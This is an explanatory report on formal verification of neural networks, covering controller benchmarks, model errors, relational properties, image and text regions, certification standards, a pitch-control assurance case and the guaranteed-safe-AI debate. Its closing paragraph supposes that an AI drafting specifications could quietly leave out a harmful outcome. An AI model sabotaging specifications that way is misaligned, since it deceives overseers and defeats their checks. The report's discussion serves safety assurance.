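The number of state variables does not determine how hard a controller is to verify. Two tools verified the 12-variable quadrotor, but no tool verified the four-variable spacecraft. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this failure to the spacecraft's nonlinear speed limit. Robust training made the robot's controller much easier to verify. All these controllers are small, with at most 1,000 neurons.

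When a tool fails, its developers sometimes verify a smaller set of initial states. JuliaReach can prove the quadrotor requirement if each initial range is one hundredth as wide. For a cart that balances a pole, CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank all four initial ranges to 40% of their width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

Even a full proof may cover only a mild scenario. The cruise control benchmark requires the distance to the car in front to stay above 10 + 1.4v, where v is the following car's speed. But the car in front brakes at only about 2 m/s², far less than in an emergency stop.

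*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) places the controller and the dynamics for the whole period in one graph, so that bounds on later states can keep their dependence on earlier ones. Its tool, CLIPPER, splits neurons as α,β-CROWN does and can also split the range of a state partway through the period. On two benchmarks, splitting later states gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the initial states the same number of times.

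CLIPPER, tested on versions of the competition's systems that move in discrete time steps, verified six of the eight cases in which the requirement holds. Its times ranged from 0.5 seconds for cruise control to 865 seconds for the robot with ordinary training. Neither CLIPPER nor any other tool that could attempt the quadrotor and the spacecraft verified them. CORA was one of the tools that failed on the discrete-time quadrotor, but it verified the continuous-time version in 33 seconds, so success on one version does not guarantee success on another.

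### When the dynamics model is wrong

A proof about a controller holds for the equations in the graph, but the physical system may behave differently. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the state grows by 60% per step instead of 50%. A state that starts at 1.7, inside the certified region, then moves to 1.72, 1.75 and so on, and never returns.

The competition's single pendulum shows that the same controller can pass or fail a requirement depending on how time is modelled. The pendulum's angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. The controller updates its output every 0.05 seconds and holds it constant in between. Three tools modelled these periodic updates and verified the requirement. The fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously, and it found a violation. Akinwande and colleagues advanced the pendulum in discrete steps,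 assuming that its rate of change stays constant during each step, and also found that the requirement fails.

Some models of a system's dynamics are approximations learned from data. In the quadrotor stability benchmark, the dynamics come from a small ReLU network trained to imitate the real equations. This makes the problem easier for verifiers, but a proof doesn't guarantee anything about the quadrotor unless someone also bounds that network's error.

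The usual remedy is to include the uncertainty in the input region. In the one-dimensional example, the growth factor can become a second input ranging from 1.4 to 1.6. The decrease condition then holds for starting values between −1.6 and 1.6 with κ = 0.02, so the certified region is smaller but covers every growth factor from 1.4 to 1.6. Li and colleagues give a similar condition for outside disturbances of limited size. Engineers still have to justify the limits with measurements, because a verifier cannot supply them.

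### Properties that compare two inputs

Some requirements, such as monotonicity, concern how a network's outputs for different inputs relate to one another. For example, a database program may use a network to estimate how many rows a query will return, and a broader query should never get a lower estimate. A counterexample to this requirement must be a pair of inputs.

Global robustness also compares pairs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* defines it for one output N of a network over a whole input space Ω:

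for all x and x′ in Ω, if no coordinate differs by more than ε, then |N(x) − N(x′)| ≤ δ

Local robustness fixes one of the two inputs in advance, but under this condition both can be anywhere in Ω. It suits a controller, whose commands should not jump when its sensor readings barely change. A useful classifier's answers can't satisfy it over the whole input space, because some pairs of nearby inputs lie on opposite sides of a class boundary.

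A verifier can run two copies of the network side by side, but bounding each copy separately gives a loose bound on the difference between their outputs. For the three-neuron network from the earlier sections, interval bounds on the output run from −1.5 to 4.5, which shows only that two outputs differ by at most 6. Tracking the difference between the copies through each layer gives a tighter bound. If each input differs by at most 0.1, the first two pre-activations differ by at most 0.2 and the third by at most 0.1. A ReLU never increases a difference, so the outputs differ by at most 0.2 + 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.6. The true maximum is 0.2, which occurs between (0.1, 0.5) and (0, 0.6).

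The same paper extends branch and bound to these differences. Its method, SABRE, splits a problem by whether a neuron's pre-activation is higher in the first copy or the second. On 817 problems, including some from ACAS Xu, this worked better than splitting the neurons of each copy. The method is incomplete because a ReLU's output difference can remain uncertain even when the sign of its input difference is known.

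Until 2026, the competition's file format, VNN-LIB, could not express such properties directly, so benchmark designers built them into the networks. For an aircraft taxiing controller, the limits on the output depend on the input, so designers added a connection that copies the input to the output. For a power grid, designers wrote the physical constraints as extra network layers because the format had no sine or cosine. These workarounds put part of the requirement into the network file, where a mistake is harder to notice.

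VNN-LIB 2.0 allows nonlinear conditions and several networks in one specification. Ladner and colleagues list four benchmarks that exist only in the new format, each with 50 problems. One covers monotonicity in ACAS Xu networks, and another covers adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN had the best score on all four, though it did not necessarily solve every problem.

### What a camera sees

ACAS Xu and the controllers have inputs with physical meanings, such as distance and speed. But a camera image has thousands of pixel values, and nobody can write a formula for the images that contain a pedestrian. This is why networks are trained to recognise pedestrians.

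Engineers therefore start from labelled photographs and require the network's answer to stay correct under specified changes. In the competition's object detection benchmark, the verifier checks whether at least one of the network's bounding boxes still identifies the object in a photograph after small changes to the pixels. A proof shows that the network will still detect a pedestrian it detected in the original photograph. It doesn't cover a different pedestrian, or a photograph of the same one taken a second later.

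The MetaRoom benchmark uses a physical change instead, the movement of an indoor camera. Its designers calculate how the image changes as the camera moves along one axis or turns about another, record the lowest and highest value of each pixel, and give the verifier the box formed by these ranges. The camera's position is a single number, but the box has 5,376 dimensions and contains a vast number of images the camera could never produce. Near the edge of an object, a small movement can switch a pixel from the object to the background, giving it a wide range.

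This is one reason the movements are so small, about 10⁻⁵ metres in either direction. Covering one centimetre of travel would take 500 such boxes in a row, and a metre would take 50,000. Each proof is quick enough that this might be feasible along one axis in one room, but covering combinations of movement and rotation would take far more boxes.

### Which sentences a box contains

The same problem arises with text, because no formula describes all the ways to ask a question. The competition's safeNLP benchmark uses the sentence classifiers described earlier. One recognises when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and the other recognises medical questions that could lead to harmful advice. The verifier checks each classifier on a box around the 30-number vectors of a sentence's altered versions.

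A short calculation gives a rough idea of how often a new paraphrase falls outside the box. Suppose that the box encloses n versions of a sentence and that a new version comes from the same process. In any one coordinate, the chance that the new value is the lowest or highest of all n + 1 is 2/(n + 1). If the 30 coordinates vary independently, the new version falls inside the box with probability

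(1 − 2/(n + 1))³⁰

This is 0.2% with 10 versions, 55% with 100, and 94% with 1,000. These figures are only a rough guide, because real coordinates are not independent and users may phrase things in ways the designers' process never would. Still, they show that a box around a handful of paraphrases could miss almost all the others.

A box may also contain sentences that need a different answer. "Are you a robot?" asks about the chatbot's identity, but "Do you like robots?" does not. If the second sentence's vector lies inside the box around the first, a proof that every point in the box gets the first sentence's answer guarantees that the classifier gets the second one wrong. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem with digits whose meaning changed inside a certified ball. Developers can look for such cases by converting a large collection of labeled sentences to vectors and checking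 which ones fall inside each box. The check takes little compute and would also show how many paraphrases the boxes miss.

### The objection to small balls

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that research on tiny perturbations had little to do with real security, because attackers seldom have to keep their changes too small to notice. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down. An attacker can also look for ordinary inputs that the system already gets wrong. On this view, researchers study small norm balls mainly because they are easy to define, and a proof for such a ball protects against an attack that few people would choose.

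The objection is strong for images, since no certificate for a small ball covers a sign that has fallen over. Small balls still have some value, because a network that fails on an invisible change has a real defect, and a standard region makes it easier to compare verifiers. But passing such a test is weak evidence of security. The objection hardly applies to ACAS Xu and the controllers, because their regions consist of physical situations and can be large.

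A generative model can define the region of inputs to verify. The competition's cGAN benchmark uses a network that generates road images from five numbers: the distance to the vehicle ahead and four that control the surroundings. A small change in these numbers can alter every pixel. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two networks as one and checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the first network. α,β-CROWN proved eight of the 21 properties and refuted 12. Another benchmark uses a generator to slant handwritten digits.

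This makes the regions more realistic, but the proof then depends on the generator, just as a proof about a controller depends on its dynamics model. If the generator never produces images of snow, the proof does not cover snow. The generator may also produce images that no camera would record, and a counterexample among those may be harmless.

Another response is to check during operation whether a certificate applies. For the one-dimensional controller, a monitor can confirm that |x| is below 1.8 and switch to a backup if it is not. It can also check the decrease condition at every step. If the true growth is 60%, a start at 1.7 leads to 1.72. The proof rules out any increase, so the monitor detects after one step that the model is wrong.

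Monitoring works less well for images. A new photograph is almost never within a small ball around one that engineers have certified. The system could run a verifier on a ball around each new photograph, but a proof would show only that the answer is stable there. If the network misclassifies a pedestrian as a shadow, it may make the same error throughout the ball.

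## What evidence standards and safety arguments ask for

Official documents usually describe what a developer must show about robustness and leave the method open. Proof is normally one permitted method among several.

### The ISO/IEC standards

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC cover the robustness of neural networks in their 24029 series. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) explains how to use formal methods, the mathematical techniques behind verifiers such as α,β-CROWN. According to its introduction, statistical analysis can demonstrate robustness, but "proving it requires some form of formal analysis".

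The standard is voluntary, so it does not oblige anyone to use formal methods. But a developer who claims to follow it must meet every clause that contains "shall". For example, the developer must define the network's domain (its set of possible inputs) by clear attributes and state which input and output values a claim covers. A claim of stability, meaning that the output stays the same as the input varies, must hold throughout the domain and not just for a set of examples, so a perturbation sweep cannot establish it, however many images it includes.

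Part 3 covers statistical methods, which its December 2025 draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes as "not sound" but able to explore the whole input space and find counterexamples. The draft requires developers to choose and justify a pass threshold before the assessment, which stops them from setting it just below their result. They must also test meaningful combinations of perturbations, which can do far more harm than single ones. If the deployed network uses different arithmetic or a different order of operations, the draft recommends testing the effect of the change.

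### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft in Europe. In a paper for other aviation authorities, EASA (2026) includes robustness testing in the evidence it expects for AI systems. It suggests asking whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the developer verified the model's robustness. The paper does not name a verification technique.

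EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied formal methods in a project called ForMuLA, which reported in April 2023. They tested the methods on a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last, for use in ground maintenance. EASA concludes that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of its certification objectives. The report recommends no specific tools, and EASA notes that the tools need to scale better. Collins Aerospace (2023) describes the outcome more strongly, as a proposal to make formal methods an "anticipated means of compliance", which would make them an optional way for a developer to meet an objective. Kaulen and colleagues list a Collins benchmark on remaining useful life in the 2025 verification competition, so verifiers can already handle at least some networks of this kind.

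EASA published the second issue of its main guidance, a concept paper, in March 2024. A proposed third issue, open for comment until 12 August (EASA, 2026), adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no human user present. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications that would become part of its rules. A second proposal would apply them to particular areas of aviation and is due in 2026, according to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025).

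SAE International and its European partner, EUROCAE, are writing the aviation industry's own standard, ARP6983 / ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, limits the first issue to supervised learning completed before deployment. Developers could not use the standard for functions above assurance level C, on a scale where level A is for failures that could be catastrophic. The presentation calls for performance requirements and thresholds but does not mention formal methods. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. Publication was planned for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

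### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". It does not define an appropriate level or mention formal methods. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues argue in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) that this leaves developers with little concrete guidance on demonstrating compliance.

European standards are meant to spell out the legal requirements in detail. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a developer who follows the standard can presume that a system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects, including robustness, on which the Commission has requested standards.

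Work on the robustness standard is at an early stage. AESIA's *Robustness guideline*, a non-binding guide from Spain's AI regulator, still refers to an earlier plan to cover accuracy and robustness in Part 2 of standard 18229. By July 2026, Part 2 was about transparency, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed no part on robustness among the main drafts. Robustness became a separate project, Part 5, on 4 August 2026, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* entry from DIN, the German standards body.

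The standard is therefore unlikely to guide many developers soon, but the legal deadlines have also been postponed. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). The high-risk rules now apply to standalone systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to the standards first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

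Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity and errors or faults under robustness. A developer may therefore need two standards, even though a verifier can check both in the same way. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, is further along, with publication planned for January 2027. The Act applies to aircraft through changes to aviation law, and EASA drafted its 2025 specifications in response to the Act's high-risk requirements.

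| Document | Status in late 2026 | Treatment of formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Published in 2023, voluntary | Explains how to use them |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Draft from December 2025 | Treats them as complementary |
| EASA concept paper | Issue 2 published, Issue 3 proposed | Permits them for some objectives |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft, due 31 December 2026 | Not mentioned in the 2025 presentation |
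| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not mentioned |
| EN 18229-5 (robustness) | Project begun in August 2026 | No published text |

### A safety argument for one controller

A safety argument, or assurance case, divides a requirement into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. It can combine different kinds of evidence. NASA (2024) has identified evidence that such an argument needs for machine-learnt components in aircraft.

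Take the one-dimensional controller from the previous section. Let x be the difference between an aircraft's pitch and the commanded pitch, in units of 5 degrees. The requirement is that this difference never exceeds 8 degrees, so x must stay between −1.6 and 1.6. The controller receives the reading x + e, where e is the sensor error, and the next state is

a·x − clip(x + e)

Here a is the factor by which the deviation would grow without control, and clip limits the controller's push to between −1 and 1. Suppose a lies between 1.4 and 1.6 and e lies between −0.6 and 0.6, which is 3 degrees either way.

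If x is between 0 and 1.6, the push is at least the smaller of 1 and x − 0.6. The next state is therefore at most the larger of 1.6x − 1 and 0.6x + 0.6. Both reach their highest value, 1.56, at x = 1.6. The push is also at most x + 0.6, so the next state is at least 0.4x − 0.6, which is never below −0.6. For negative x, the same bounds hold with the signs reversed.

The next state is therefore always within 1.56, and the same reasoning applies to every later step of the flight. For a more complicated controller, a verifier could check the same claim by treating x, a and e as inputs.

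The proof doesn't establish that a and e stay within their limits or that the flight computer runs the verified network, so those claims need other evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| If a and e stay within their limits, the deviation never exceeds 8 degrees | Proof | A bug in the verifier or an error in the equation for the next state |
| a stays within its limits, and at least one of two sensors is accurate to 1 degree | Statistical test on recorded flights | Conditions in service that the recorded flights did not include |
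| The flight computer's output is within 0.04 of the verified network's | Attack campaign on the flight computer | An input that the search missed |
| If the sensors disagree too much, a backup controller takes over safely | Runtime monitor | A backup that cannot recover from a deviation of 8 degrees |

The limit of 0.04 is the gap the proof leaves between 1.56 and 1.6. An attack on the flight computer would look for a reading at which its output differs by more than this. This controller has only one input, with about 2.1 billion 32-bit numbers in its range, so engineers could test every reading. Five inputs would have far too many combinations to test.

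The proof also determines how accurate the sensors must be. Each sensor should be accurate to 0.2, or 1 degree. The monitor switches to the backup if the two readings differ by more than 0.4, which cannot happen while both sensors work. If at least one sensor is accurate and there is no alarm, the other can be wrong by at most 0.6, which is the error the proof allows. Ice that shifts both readings by the same amount would invalidate this reasoning, because the monitor would not detect the shift.

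By the 3/n rule, 3,000 recorded flights without a fault in a given sensor would show, with 95% confidence, that it fails on fewer than about one flight in 1,000. If both sensors meet that limit and fail independently, they will fail on the same flight less than once in a million flights. Testing the complete aircraft to the same standard would take about 3 million flights. The proof makes the smaller number of flights sufficient by showing that one working sensor is enough, but that number is too small if the sensors' faults have a common cause.

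None of this evidence shows that 8 degrees is a safe limit. Engineers have to justify that figure from their knowledge of the aircraft.

### From test points to every operating input

Certificates at separate test points would not have been enough for the first claim in the table, because each guarantee holds only near its own test point, a drawback ISO/IEC also point out.

Suppose engineers certify 1,000 random combinations of x, a and e, and each certificate covers a box 2% as wide as the full range in each direction. Each box fills 0.02³, or 8 millionths, of the region, so together they fill at most 0.8%. The certificates don't rule out failures anywhere else in the region.

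Certificates support a statistical claim if the test points are a random sample of operating conditions. If a verifier certifies all 3,000 points in such a sample, then with 95% confidence at least 99.9% of operating inputs have no failure within the certified distance. This claim is stronger than passing 3,000 tests would support, but it still allows failures within that distance for up to 0.1% of inputs.

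To cover every possible input, the certified boxes must leave no gaps. Dividing each input variable's range into 50 intervals gives 125,000 boxes for three variables and about 313 million for five. Branch and bound usually needs fewer because it splits only undecided boxes. The property must also specify the correct output for each box, rather than only require that the output stay the same within it.

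Ordinary tests can also prove the claim if engineers know a limit on how fast the output can change. In the pitch example, the next state changes by at most 1.6 for each unit of x, 1.6 for each unit of a and 1 for each unit of e. Engineers can divide the region into cubes with sides of 0.019 and test the centre of each one. Every point is within 0.0095 of a centre in each coordinate, so its next state differs from the tested one by at most 4.2 × 0.0095, or just under 0.04. Every tested value is at most 1.56, so the next state stays within the limit of 1.6 throughout the region. This takes about 119,000 tests. Without the limits on the rate of change, the same tests would prove nothing about the points between the centres.

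Collins Aerospace has worked on the related problem of bounding a network's error on inputs that were not in its training data. Such bounds are usually statistical and hold with a stated confidence, but Clavière's *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* presents a formal method that gives a mathematical guarantee.

All these approaches need a definition of the operating inputs. ISO/IEC note that this definition is harder to write when individual inputs have no meaning. For a camera, engineers may have to settle for a statistical claim about all images and proofs about small regions around some of them.

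### The dispute over guarantees for advanced AI

Some researchers want similar guarantees for far more capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, argues for this. Its co-authors include Christian Szegedy, who helped discover adversarial examples, and Clark Barrett, who co-wrote *Reluplex*. Their approach has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the pitch example, the equation for the next state is the world model and the 8-degree limit is the specification.

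They argue that tests are too weak for systems that could cause a catastrophe, because testers cannot try every situation. Their proposal allows for uncertainty, since the world model can be probabilistic and the guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm. People could avoid proofs about billions of weights by having an advanced AI design a controller, program or plan that is simple enough to verify, and then using only the verified result.

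Andrew Dickson set out the main objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as far as its model of that world is accurate. For some of the threats that matter most, such as engineered diseases, nobody has a detailed enough model of the human body and its surroundings. Even with a good model, a prediction might depend on measurements that nobody can make. Dickson also doubted that AI would help overcome these obstacles before dangerous systems arrived.

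Writing the specification is a separate problem. An 8-degree limit is easy to write down, but "do not help anyone to cause serious harm" has no accepted formula. A narrower specification, such as a list of forbidden outputs, may be verifiable but still miss most of the harm.

Supporters can reply that tests have the same weakness, because they also assume that future conditions will resemble the ones tested. The assumptions in a formal argument are at least explicit, so engineers can widen the assumed ranges or check during operation that conditions stay within them. But they can only do this if they can identify and measure the relevant quantities. That is possible in the pitch example, which has three, but not for a system that advises millions of people, because nobody can list all the ways it affects the world.

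Results from 2025 and 2026 support both sides. The stability proofs for neural network controllers are a working example of all three components, though on a small scale. Nazeri and colleagues' upper limits on the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer still depended on sampling. EASA is also extending its aviation guidance to more advanced systems without waiting for general proofs, and its proposed third issue covers automation with no human user present.

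AI has already removed some of the obstacles to using formal methods. It can write long proofs that a computer checks, and two researchers built Vibecheck, a competitive verifier, mostly with an AI programming agent. AI could therefore eliminate much of the labour that made formal methods expensive.

Scale remains a partial obstacle. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that a "no" answer to such a problem does not always have a short proof. If they are right, some robust networks have no short proof of robustness for a human or AI to find. A better prover also cannot prove a property that is false. AI could avoid both problems by designing systems that are easier to verify, as certified training already does for small classifiers.

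AI could also draft specifications and world models, but a computer cannot check these the way it checks a proof. People have to decide whether a specification expresses what they want, and only measurements can show whether a world model is accurate. If the AI that drafts them is the system people are worried about, it could leave out a harmful outcome, and the proof would still be valid.
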